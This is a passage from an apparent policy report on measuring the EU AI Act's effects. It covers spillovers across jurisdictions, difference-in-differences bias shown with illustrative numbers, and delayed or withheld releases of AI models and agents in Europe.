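| United Kingdom | No statute on frontier models; companies give the AI Security Institute access voluntarily | – | Yes, by agreement | Product, availability, local harm |
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 | The largest ones | Product, except marks on images, video and audio; availability |
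| New York (RAISE Act) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | 1 January 2027 | The largest ones | Product, availability |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Similar duties, plus compulsory outside evaluation | Approved by June 2026 | The largest ones | Product, availability |
| United States, federal | No general duty to test; voluntary access before release and a voluntary accord | June and September 2026 | Yes, if they take part | Product; availability, unless Washington itself restricts exports |
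| China | Security assessment and registration for public chatbots; labels on AI content | August 2023; September 2025 | Mostly not; the leading American chatbots are not on offer | None for American models |
| South Korea (AI Basic Act) | Risk management for the largest models; notices and labels for generative AI | 22 January 2026 | Yes, if they serve Korean users | Availability; product, except labels |
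| Japan | A 2025 law to promote AI, without penalties; voluntary guidelines | 2025 | Yes, voluntarily | Product, availability, local harm |
| Switzerland | No AI statute; plans to adapt existing laws to the Council of Europe's AI convention | – | Yes, as sellers | Product, availability, local harm |
| Norway | Plans to adopt the EU Act itself | When it applies there | Yes | None once it applies |

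The table shows that surprisingly little of the United States is still untreated. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (CSIS wrongly gives January 2027). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations by developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, and New York's final text uses the same test. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026, made by xAI and OpenAI, and around fifteen between the two thresholds. Developers seldom publish the compute behind their newest models, so the true number above 10^26 is probably higher. Still, some models fall under the EU's heavier duties but not California's.

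Those models can partly isolate the EU's effect. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, sells it in Europe and lengthens its outside testing. SB 53 cannot be the reason unless the company also has a larger model that SB 53 covers. A company with both models will probably use the same procedures for both.

State laws contaminate the control group, and they also add a second possible cause of changes in the treated group. California's duties fall on the developer, which has one set of safety staff. If OpenAI published more about its testing in the spring of 2026, it may have been preparing for EU enforcement in August or complying with a Californian law already in force. Europeans would see the improvement either way. Replacing the United States with Japan in the comparison would not solve this problem.

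The laws differ enough on outside testing to be of some use. The EU's Act does not require it, while the Code does, except for models similar to ones already judged safe and for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, after legislators in both states dropped a stricter version. Illinois kept the requirement for outside testing in SB 315. If outside testing increased between August 2025 and the passage of SB 315, a researcher could more or less rule out American law as the cause. After that, the Illinois rule could also explain an increase, even at a developer that refused to sign the Code.

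Incident counts are hard to compare across jurisdictions because reporting rules differ. CSIS describes American state laws that define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person, serious damage to the environment and violations of fundamental rights. Identical events in Europe and California could therefore be recorded in one place but not the other. Under the Code, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California usually allows 15 days, or 24 hours when someone's life is in imminent danger.

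The US federal government has been slower to impose binding rules. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of the state laws in the table may not last. Attitudes shifted in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. In June the White House created a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to models before release. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

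On 29 September 2026 six companies, including Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press described it as the companies' promise to police themselves. Both the accord and the EU's Code are voluntary, so an evaluator who counts one as a treatment should count the other. Meta declined to sign the Code but signed the accord, so an increase in its outside auditing in 2027 would be hard to attribute to the EU.

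One federal measure was binding and directly affected Europeans. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not American citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. An evaluator who attributed either model's absence in Paris that month to the AI Act would have been wrong, because the US directive caused it.

South Korea shows how the two routes can combine. Slaughter and May find that its Basic Act shares a tiered approach to risk and transparency duties with the EU's law. CEPA stresses the differences, noting that Korean developers of "high-impact" systems do not need an outside audit before launch and that fines are capped at 30 million won (about €21,000). If Korean legislators borrowed from the EU's law, part of the Basic Act's effect is an indirect effect of that law. But developers facing such small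 fines may change little, so an evaluator would do better to check what changed in Korean products than to assume South Korea is fully treated because the statute exists.

The dates also leave little room for a before-and-after comparison with the United States. For only five months, from August to December 2025, the EU had binding frontier rules and no American state did. During those months the AI Office could not yet impose fines, California's governor signed SB 53, and New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act. A company preparing for several laws at once would not have waited until January to start complying.

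### Checking one place for one duty

The UK is probably the most useful candidate for an untreated jurisdiction, and an evaluator might use the watermark to examine it. Suppose a university wants to know whether students hand in less AI-written work once the text carries a hidden mark. It compares essays from Dublin and Belfast before and after OpenAI's change. The cities are two hours apart, and their students use the same chatbots in the same language.

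Belfast passes the legal check. Bristows' *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* confirms that neither the Act nor the transparency code applies directly in the UK. Belfast passes the company check only in part, because OpenAI does not mark British users' text but Anthropic's newest models do. The evaluator would therefore have to ask which chatbot each student used and leave out those who rely on Claude. Even then, some students in Dublin will move from ChatGPT to a tool that does not mark its text, so essays there may carry fewer marks without containing less AI writing.

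Marked text can also reach Belfast by a less visible route. Bristows notes that British companies fall under the rules if they sell AI systems in the EU. A Belfast firm that sells an essay-editing tool on both sides of the border, built on OpenAI's models, may therefore have to mark its output for customers in Dublin. It can do so by turning on the watermark that OpenAI offers to business customers. If the firm runs one service for all its users, students in Belfast will get marked text too, even though OpenAI itself does not mark the model's output in Britain.

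## What an EU-versus-US comparison measures when both sides are affected

In most places an evaluator might compare with the EU, such as Belfast, some chatbots follow EU rules and others do not. People will compare the EU with the United States anyway, because the data are easy to find and a cleaner comparison is not. The number they get is exactly the AI Act's effect on the EU minus its effect on the United States.

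### Two effects in one number

Mealli and Viviens derive this result without assuming anything about how a law in one group affects the other. They define τ1 (tau-one) as the average difference between the treated group's outcomes and what they would have been if neither group had the law. They define τ0 (tau-zero) as the average difference between the comparison group's outcomes when the treated group has the law and what they would have been if neither group had it. Under the usual assumption of no interference, τ0 is zero.

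Call the change that a place would have gone through without the law its trend. Then:

change in the EU = EU trend + τ1

change in the US = US trend + τ0

Difference-in-differences subtracts the second line from the first. If the two trends are equal, they cancel:

DiD = τ1 − τ0

So the evaluator still has to assume that the EU and US would have followed parallel trends if the Act existed nowhere, and that anticipation of the Act did not affect outcomes in the "before" year.

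Suppose an evaluator scores, out of 100, how well developers monitor their models after release in the EU and the US. Such monitoring is one of the few safety practices that can differ between countries. Both markets score 40 before the Act, and both would have reached 50 without it because monitoring was already improving. The Act raises the European score above 50, and some developers extend their European procedures to American accounts.

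| | Before | After, if nobody had the law | After, with the law in the EU | Observed change | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 40 | 50 | 70 | +30 | τ1 = 20 |
| US | 40 | 50 | 62 | +22 | τ0 = 12 |
| EU minus US | | | | 8 | 8 |

The evaluator cannot see the third or last column. They see monitoring rise from 40 to 70 in Europe and from 40 to 62 in the United States, subtract the US increase of 22 from the European increase of 30, and report that the Act raised monitoring by 8 points. The Act actually raised it by 20 points in Europe and 12 in the United States.

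The evaluator would also get an estimate of 8 if the Act had added 8 points in Europe and none in America. The same estimate would result if developers had moved staff from American accounts to European ones, so that Europe gained 5 points and America lost 3. It would even result if the Act had tied up so many people in paperwork that monitoring got worse in both places, by 4 points in Europe and 12 in America. Infinitely many pairs of effects fit the estimate, including some in which the law helped and others in which it did harm. Collecting more data does not narrow them down, because even perfect measurements of both places would give one equation with two unknowns. A significance test on the estimate only tests whether the law affected the two places differently.

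τ1 is the effect of the whole EU having the law at once, including any effects that member states have on each other. France legislating alone could have had a different effect, because a developer might well give up the French market rather than comply, but would be much more reluctant to give up the EU.

### How much of the effect spills over

One way to see how far wrong the estimate could be is to write the spillover as a share, λ (lambda), of the effect in the EU. Then τ0 = λτ1, the estimate equals (1 − λ)τ1, and

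τ1 = DiD / (1 − λ)

The table applies this to the estimate of 8. The last column subtracts τ1 from the 30-point rise observed in the EU to give the change that would have happened there without the law.

| Share that spills over (λ) | Effect in the EU (τ1) | Effect in the US (τ0) | EU change without the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 0 | +22.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 0.9 | +21.1 |
| 0.2 | 10.0 | 2.0 | +20.0 |
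| 0.3 | 11.4 | 3.4 | +18.6 |
| 0.4 | 13.3 | 5.3 | +16.7 |
| 0.5 | 16.0 | 8.0 | +14.0 |
| 0.6 | 20.0 | 12.0 | +10.0 |
| 0.7 | 26.7 | 18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.8 | 40.0 | 32.0 | −10.0 |
| 0.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | −50.0 |

The true row is 0.6, but it can't be determined from the two observed changes alone. Dividing the American rise by the European one gives 22/30, or about 0.73, which is too high because both rises include the same 10 points of ordinary improvement. The ratio would be right only if monitoring would not have changed without the law. Putting that ratio into the formula gives τ1 = 30, which attributes the entire European rise to the law.

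The last column rules out some rows. With λ at 0.9, the European score would have had to fall from 40 to −10 without the law, which is impossible. With λ at 0.8, it would have had to fall to 30, which is possible but strange for an industry that had been promising more safety work. An evaluator who assumes that monitoring would not have got worse without the law can conclude that τ1 is at most 30. If they also assume that the spillover was not negative, τ1 is at least 8. The range from 8 to 30 is wide, but it contains the true value and rests on two assumptions that readers can dispute.

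The error in τ1 also grows with λ. If the evaluator mismeasures the difference by 2 points, τ1 is off by 4 points when λ is 0.5 and by 20 when λ is 0.9. With perhaps 5 to 15 developers to observe, errors of that size are likely.

If developers comply fully with the Act worldwide, λ equals 1 and the formula is undefined because it divides by zero. As with outside testing that a developer does once per model, the estimate is zero whether the Act added 20 points in both places or had no effect.

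The watermark duty comes close to showing both extremes. Assume for simplicity that each company marks all the text its rules cover and that neither would have marked any without the Act. ChatGPT's marked share goes from 0 to 100 percent in Dublin and stays at 0 in Toronto, so the estimate is 100 points, which is correct. Claude's marked share goes from 0 to 100 percent in both cities, so the estimate is zero, although the Act had the same effect in Dublin. If the evaluator pools the two chatbots and they have equal market shares, the estimate is 50 points and λ is 0.5, so the formula gives the correct effect of 100 points. This calculation is possible only because both companies announced where their watermarks apply. Nobody has published a comparable λ for safety testing or monitoring.

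### Assumptions that narrow the range

Economists often deal with spillovers by arguing informally that an estimate is "if anything, too small". Mealli and Viviens set out the assumptions behind such arguments. The table applies these assumptions to the invented monitoring scores, where the true effect in the EU is 20.

| What the evaluator assumes | What follows for τ1 | In the example |
|---|---|---|
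| The spillover is zero or positive | τ1 is at least DiD | At least 8 |
| The spillover is zero or negative | τ1 is at most DiD | At most 8 (wrong) |
| The spillover is smaller in size than the effect in the EU | τ1 has the same sign as DiD | Positive |
| Nothing would have changed without the law | τ1 is the EU's own change | 30 (wrong) |
| Without the law, the score would have changed by at most 15 points either way | τ1 is the EU's own change, give or take 15 | Between 15 and 45 |

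The estimate is a lower bound only in the first row, and only if parallel trends and no anticipation also hold. Mealli and Viviens think it is reasonable to assume the sign of a spillover when the evaluator understands how the effect spreads, as when vaccinating some people protects others. They are more doubtful when the effect works through a whole market, because its sign is then hard to guess. Global compliance is more like the vaccine case, since a company that copies its European procedure into America moves both scores in the same direction. So if global compliance is the only channel, an EU-versus-US estimate understates the effect.

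The bound gets tighter if the evaluator knows the spillover's minimum size. Suppose companies' records show that European procedures account for at least 5 points of the American rise. Since τ1 = DiD + τ0, the effect in Europe is at least 13. (Mealli and Viviens print this inequality as τ1 ≤ DiD − k, where k is the minimum spillover. That does not follow from their own formula, and the correct version is τ1 ≥ DiD + k.)

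The third row is useful to someone who doesn't know the sign of the effect. Mealli and Viviens give the example of a new mine, whose pollution drifts but should harm the people next to it most, whatever the harm is. They also discuss a study by Bleemer of California's 1998 ban on affirmative action, which compared minority students with everyone else. The ban probably helped some of the comparison students get in, but they outnumbered the minority students by about four to one, so the average effect on them should have been smaller. That reasoning depends on a benefit that shrinks as more people share it, whereas a filter that a developer builds for Europe does not get weaker when it also covers Americans.

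The assumption can also fail because the EU and the US start at different levels. Suppose, again with invented figures, that monitoring already scores 80 in the EU and 40 in the US, and that the Act leads developers to adopt a single worldwide standard that scores 85. The EU gains 5 points and the US gains 45, so the estimate is −40, and an evaluator relying on the third row would wrongly conclude that the Act had made monitoring in the EU worse. Mealli and Viviens word the assumption to allow equal effects, but their proof needs the effect in the treated group to be larger. If both effects are 20, the estimate is zero, and an evaluator can't tell from it whether the Act improved monitoring or made it worse.

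The last two rows use no comparison group and are based instead on how far each place would have moved by itself. Mealli and Viviens consider this the more promising approach when spillovers reach everyone. The Act had no effect on monitoring in Europe only if the score would have risen by 30 points without it, and a reader can judge whether that is believable. For frontier AI it might be, since developers were changing their practices quickly for several reasons at once. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026), in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals*, use each place's own past to forecast how it would have moved. They find this more credible than a comparison group when spillovers reach everyone, at least in the short term.

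The choice of assumption matters a great deal in the New Jersey minimum-wage study. Average employment in the New Jersey restaurants rose by 0.59 full-time-equivalent workers, from 20.44 to 21.03, while in Pennsylvania it fell by 2.16, from 23.33 to 21.17. The estimate of 2.75 extra workers therefore comes mostly from the fall in Pennsylvania. New Jersey's law may have caused part of that fall by drawing workers across the Delaware. If the law raised employment in Pennsylvania, 2.75 would be a lower bound on its effect in New Jersey. If employment would have stayed level in both states without the law, the law added 0.59 workers per restaurant in New Jersey and removed 2.16 in Pennsylvania. Rejecting that last reading requires believing that Pennsylvania's restaurants would have lost roughly a tenth of their workers in under a year even without the law. Mealli and Viviens point out that the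 data are even consistent with the law having reduced employment in both states.

### When the estimate is too large

If the law pushes the comparison group in the opposite direction from the treated group, subtracting the comparison group's change makes the estimated effect larger. Suppose a developer tests 20 risky features a year on the public in the EU and 20 in the US. After the Act, it moves 6 of the EU tests to the US. The EU count falls to 14 and the US count rises to 26, so the estimated effect is a fall of 12 tests a year, twice the fall in the EU.

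| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| US | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| EU minus US | | | −12 |

The Act moved 6 risky trials out of the EU and prevented none, since the total is 40 in both years, but the evaluator reports that it prevented 12. Moving the trials makes Europeans better off if the danger is local, such as a feature that gives its users bad medical advice. It makes nobody better off if the danger is that a trial causes harm across borders.

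Both kinds of spillover can happen at once. A developer might extend its European monitoring to American accounts while moving its riskiest trials to America. An evaluator can then treat the estimate for monitoring as a lower bound, but not the estimate for trials.

Something like the relocation example may have happened with cigarettes. California added a tax of 25 cents a pack in 1989. A well-known study of the tax used a synthetic control, a mix of untreated places weighted to track California closely before the tax. Cao and Dowd (2019), in *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, revisited the data because Californian smokers could buy cigarettes in neighbouring states. They estimate that sales per person in Nevada rose significantly in the first two years. Nevada had a large weight in the standard mix, so this rise made California's fall in sales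 look bigger than it was. After Cao and Dowd adjusted for the spillover, the estimated effects for 1989 and 1990 were no longer significantly different from zero.

But Sakaguchi and Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Bayesian Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects*, studied the same tax and concluded that it reduced smoking in other states. The disagreement is probably partly due to their model, in which a single number describes how strongly each state's consumption follows that of the states it has ties to. If that number is positive, a fall in California must produce falls elsewhere, so the model cannot account for smokers who drive to Nevada to buy cigarettes. Cao and Dowd estimated a separate effect, in either direction, for each state they suspected was affected, but had to assume that the tax had no effect on the remaining states. Economists still disagree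 about the sign of a spillover in cigarette sales after more than thirty years, so an evaluator of the AI Act should be slow to assume a sign without evidence about how the spillover occurs.

### Why mixing countries does not help

Instead of comparing the EU with the United States alone, researchers can compare it with a synthetic EU, a weighted combination of the United States, Britain, Japan and other countries. Such a combination often matches the treated place's earlier path better than a single country does, but Cao and Dowd show that it does not remove the bias from spillovers. The error in the estimate is the sum of each country's weight times the spillover onto that country, with the sign reversed.

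Suppose the Act still raises monitoring by 20 points in the EU, but also raises it by 12 points in the US, 16 in Britain and 5 in Japan. If the comparison is a plain average of the three, the spillover is 11 points and the estimated effect is 9. If Britain instead gets a weight of 0.8 because it looked most like the EU before the law, and the other two get 0.1 each, the spillover is 12.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 14.5 points. The estimate drops to 5.5, so the more sophisticated method is further from the true effect. Cao and Dowd warn that this can happen systematically, because the method may give the most weight to the places where spillovers are largest. That seems likely for AI. A country resembles the EU before the law partly because the same developers sell the same products there, which is also why European procedures would reach it.

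Cao and Dowd's usual solution is to find at least one place that the law does not affect. In their example with one treated place and two comparison places, if the law affects both comparison places equally, every equation available to the evaluator contains only the difference between the treated place's effect and the spillover. Comparing the treated place with a mix of the other two then still measures τ1 − τ0, whatever the weights. If the law affects every place, the evaluator has to assume a pattern for the spillovers. Cao and Dowd give the example of spillovers that shrink exponentially with distance, an assumption they call strong and debatable even for cigarettes.

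*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) also uses distance to deal with spillovers. If a law's effects fade within, say, 60 miles, an evaluator can exclude untreated places inside that radius and compare the treated group with those beyond it. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the spillover behaves inside the radius. Butts uses this to reconcile two findings about Empowerment Zones, an American programme that offered businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One team compared the Zones with neighbourhoods that had applied and failed, most of them far away, and found that poverty fell significantly. Another compared them with neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Both findings make sense if the benefits spread a few streets beyond the boundary.

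The method needs some places with no exposure, and for a worldwide product there may be none. Butts allows for other kinds of distance, such as links in a supply chain, so "far from the EU" could mean a country whose developers do no business there. China comes closest to being unexposed, since the leading American chatbots are not offered there. But Butts also warns that distant places may be on different trends, so using them as a comparison could replace one bias with another. China has its own AI rules, its own developers and its own reasons for changing what they do, so few people would expect its trend without the Act to match Europe's.

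### When the comparison place passes its own law

The discussion so far has assumed that only one law changed. Tsai (2025) points out in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* that when New Jersey raised its minimum wage in 1992, it also cut its sales tax from 7 to 6 percent. The study of fast-food restaurants may therefore have measured some of both effects. Tsai calls the resulting error omitted event bias. In the simplest case, it equals the effect of the second event multiplied by the difference between the shares of the treated and comparison groups that the event reached.

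The error can be large. Between 2010 and 2020, American states that raised their minimum wage also tended to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. By a standard estimate, teenage employment falls by 2.97 percentage points in the year after a minimum-wage rise. When Tsai accounts for the Medicaid expansions, the estimated fall is 1.09 points and is no longer statistically significant.

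For the AI Act, the second event is the set of American state laws. Suppose, ignoring spillovers, that the Act adds 20 points to monitoring scores in the EU and the state laws add 15 in the US, on top of the 10 points that both places would have gained anyway. Scores rise by 30 points in the EU and 25 in the US, so the estimate is 5, which is how much more the Act added than the state laws did. That is useful to know, especially for a government choosing which model to copy. But someone who reads the 5 as the gain over not regulating will think the Act achieved a quarter of what it did.

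If the laws spill over in both directions, the estimate is even harder to use. Suppose the Act also adds 12 points in the US and the state laws add 9 in the EU. Europe's score rises by 10 + 20 + 9 = 39 and America's by 10 + 12 + 15 = 37, so the estimate is 2. It combines four unknown effects, because it equals the difference between the Act's effects in Europe and the US (20 − 12 = 8) minus the difference between the state laws' effects in the US and Europe (15 − 9 = 6).

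The two laws together may also do less than the sum of what each would do alone, because a developer that has already written a safety framework for California may need to change very little for the EU. Tsai identifies this as a separate source of bias and leaves it for future research.

Tsai's correction for omitted events relies on places that neither event has reached. Cao and Dowd had the same problem when they studied California's cigarette tax. After Arizona and Oregon brought in their own tobacco taxes in the mid-1990s, they could not separate the effect of California's tax on those states from the effect of the states' own laws. They trust their estimates for Nevada more because it passed no such law in the period. For frontier AI, an evaluator would need a place with no new AI law of its own and, unlike Nevada, no spillover from other jurisdictions' laws.

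## Finding models that were delayed or withheld in the EU

If no country is free of the EU's influence, an evaluator can look instead for models that are available in the United States but not in Europe. Companies sometimes launch a model in the United States weeks before Europe (a delayed release) or switch it off for users in Europe (a geofenced release). An evaluator needs such gaps to measure the availability effect. Because a gap can have causes other than the law, the evaluator also needs a list of cases with the cause of each.

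### The GovAI dataset

The most complete list is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared what happened in the EU and the UK with the American release. Where a model came late or never came, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason. They call these judgements tentative, and GovAI's technical reports get extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

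| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days, for the web app of Claude 3 Opus | none |

Meta's rates are more than twice the average in both places. The average includes Meta, so the other three companies together held back less than 11 percent of their releases in the EU. Meta's rates may be higher partly because it runs Facebook and Instagram and can train on what Europeans post there.

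The last row of the table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking by Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. British users never had to wait for the top-ranked model. People in the EU waited ten weeks, from March to May 2024, for the web app of Claude 3 Opus, then the top-ranked model. Anthropic opened the model's API, the interface that developers use to build applications, in the EU and the US at the same time, so EU developers could use the model from the first day, and others in the EU could use it through any app built on the API.

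The headline rates combine delays with non-releases, so a model that came two weeks late counts as much as one that never came. They also leave out delays that affected everyone. If a developer holds back a worldwide launch for three weeks to finish its risk report for the AI Office, Europeans and Americans get the model on the same day, and the dataset records no delay.

#### What the 68 cases are

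The GovAI researchers found 68 examples of delays and non-releases and attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The 68 are almost certainly the EU and UK cases added together, so a model held back in both places counts twice. Eleven percent of the 375 models were held back in the EU, or about 41, and 7 percent in the UK, or about 26. These add up to 67, and rounding can account for the difference. If the 68 were all separate models, no model could have been held back in both places, which is hard to believe when the EU and UK have such similar data protection laws. The number of separate models is probably closer to 41.

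This affects what an evaluator of EU law can learn from the 56. Suppose 41 of the cases were in the EU and 27 in the UK. If regulation was the main cause of all 27 UK cases, it was the main cause of 29 of the 41 EU cases, or about 71 percent. If it was the main cause of fewer UK cases, the EU share was higher. The minimum is therefore about 71 percent, provided that the researchers judged the causes correctly.

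They attributed nine other cases mainly to non-regulatory factors, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The remaining three are presumably cases they could not assign. Their reliance on public sources is a weakness here, because a company with too few servers may prefer to talk about regulation, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. The figure of 56 could therefore be too high. The researchers claim only that regulation was the primary cause in those 56 cases, not necessarily the sole one.

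#### Which regulation

The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially as it applies to training models on personal data. It seems to have affected models that handle images, audio or live video more often than text-only models. UK and EU data protection laws are broadly similar because the UK adopted the GDPR before leaving the EU, yet the rate was 11 percent in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The GovAI researchers think the EU rate was higher because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applies to language models.

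They found no strong evidence that any other regulation, including the AI Act, had caused a delay. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the dataset, when the Commission could not yet enforce them. Companies may behave differently now that they can be fined.

Delays also became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. The GovAI researchers suggest that the companies had grown from research organisations into commercial ones, with mature compliance departments and more to gain from selling everywhere, and that regulators had by then clarified some of the data protection questions. These explanations are more likely than the AI Act having made launches faster, which an evaluator might conclude from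 comparing release dates before and after August 2025.

The next few years may be even harder to interpret. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) reported that the European Parliament was considering a Digital Omnibus to make data rules more workable for AI developers. If it passes, the main cause of past delays will weaken at about the time that enforcement of the AI Act begins. The delay rate could then stay flat even if the AI Act kept more models out, because data rules would be keeping out fewer. She adds that the EU is reviewing its copyright rules, which could hold up advanced models if regulators apply them too rigidly.

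She also claims in her article that the study reveals data protection rules "stalling AI adoption". The researchers measured when models became available, not how many people used them. One of them, John Lidiard, drew a narrower conclusion, telling her that policymakers should consider delays in access when designing and implementing AI rules.

### Delays in 2024 and 2025

In the summer of 2024 Meta decided not to release the multimodal version of Llama in the EU. (Multimodal models can process images, audio or video as well as text.) ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that the company blamed "unpredictable" privacy regulation, but planned to release the model in the UK, which has a similar law. The case fits both of GovAI's patterns, since the model was not limited to text and Meta treated the UK better than the EU.

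Meta also delayed a consumer product, its assistant Meta AI, in the EU. In October 2024 it extended the assistant to Brazil, the UK and four other countries, and planned to reach a total of 43 over the following weeks. According to TechRadar's *Meta AI can imagine anything… except operating in the EU*, no country in continental Europe was on the list. Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025. On Meta's smart glasses, British users received only voice support, while Australians received all the features. Meta gave no reason for the difference.

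OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the EU or the UK, where it became available at the end of February 2025. Sora may not be among the 375 releases, since the GovAI researchers collected language models and Sora produces video. An evaluator who wants a full record of what Europeans missed has to add such products by hand.

Press coverage is a poor guide to which law caused a delay. An article in Fortune (2025) blamed Europe's legal landscape for delays to Sora, Google's Gemini, Meta's assistant, Microsoft's Copilot and Apple's AI features. In October 2024, TechRadar attributed Meta AI's absence to "recently adopted rules". Readers could easily have taken this to mean the AI Act, which had entered into force two months earlier, but Meta's complaint that summer was about privacy law. Someone who counted delays from headlines would probably attribute several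 to the AI Act that it did not cause.

In 2025, according to PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*, Apple blamed another law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), for postponing several functions in the EU. These included live translation through AirPods and a feature that shows an iPhone's screen on a Mac. The DMA is an EU competition law for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that many businesses depend on to reach their customers.

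### Siri AI, Dots and Muse

In 2026 the best-known gaps in EU availability involved agents, which act for the user instead of only answering questions. Companies release an agent as a product, often tied to one device or subscription, so access in Europe can depend on which ones a person has.

#### Siri AI

On 8 June 2026 Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant that can use personal information, see what is on the screen and act inside other apps. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), users in the EU would not get it on the iPhone, the iPad or the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. They would get it on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset.

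The dispute concerns Article 6(7) of the DMA, which requires a gatekeeper to give other companies the same access to its operating system as it gives its own products. If Siri AI can read a user's messages and send replies, a rival assistant must be able to do so too, with the user's permission. Apple objects that attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords or alter files, and that it would have to open its devices to rivals without the necessary protections. It proposed an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, to give rival assistants the same capabilities safely. Apple would launch Siri AI in the EU first, then introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months.

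The Commission rejected this. In the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, officials reply that nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from launching Siri AI. They describe Apple's request as an exemption from the law for 18 months or more, which they say would be illegal and might let Apple entrench its position in a new market while competitors waited. They also say Apple proposed nothing concrete beyond the exemption, while Apple says the Commission rejected every solution it put forward. Both sides cite the 18 months, but they disagree over whether launching before the intermediary is in place counts as late compliance or non-compliance.

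The list of products without Siri AI supports Apple's claim that the DMA was its reason. The Commission has designated Apple as a gatekeeper for iOS (the iPhone's operating system), iPadOS, the App Store and the Safari browser, but not for the Mac or the headset. Siri AI is missing on iOS, on iPadOS and on the watch, which depends on iOS. Fines under the DMA are also large enough to matter, at up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

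Siri AI has not launched on European iPhones since. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a video call between Apple's Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen on 30 June, with the launch still blocked. In late October, according to the German article *Siri AI fehlt in der EU auch mit iOS 27.2*, Apple still listed the assistant as "currently unavailable" on iPhones in the EU. Apple gave app developers new interfaces to Siri AI in early November, but *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports that the EU block remained and that Apple named no launch date. The new interfaces let other companies' apps work with Apple's assistant, but they did not open the iPhone to other companies' assistants, as the Commission wants.

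By late October Siri AI worked in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, but not in German. A settlement between Apple and the Commission would therefore let people in Portugal use it in their own language, but not people in Germany. An evaluator who attributed the whole German gap to the DMA would overstate the law's effect.

The gap also affects some app developers. Apple announced in June that developers located in the EU would be unable to test or use the new features for their iPhone apps. A company in Porto that sells its app mainly to Americans is therefore at a disadvantage in the American market, which a study of only European customers would not measure.

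#### Dots

OpenAI's agent, Dots, has its own virtual computer and can book a table, order groceries or watch a website for changes. OpenAI launched it in September 2026 for its more expensive plans. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that by early December the company had extended it, in a single rollout, to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan and to users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), where it had not been available.

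The length of the European delay for Dots depended on the subscription. Americans on the Pro plan may have had it up to three months before Europeans on the same plan, but Plus subscribers in both places apparently got it at the same time. A dataset with one release date per territory could not represent this difference.

RTTNews gives no reason for the wait. EU law does not obviously explain all of it, because the UK and Switzerland, which are outside the EU, also waited. Companies may group European countries together because their data protection laws are similar, or because one launch is easier than several. Even after the rollout, only Plus subscribers based in the United States can use ChatGPT Wallet to authorise purchases through the agent. That restriction also excludes Canadians, so the EU is probably not the reason for it.

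#### Muse

Meta released its agent, Muse, country by country. Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) dates the American launch to 8 September 2026. In early November, Mexico became the first country in Latin America to get Muse, according to UA.News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Mexico*. Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026) announced the British launch on 24 November, 77 days after the American one. Meta had not announced an EU launch by then.

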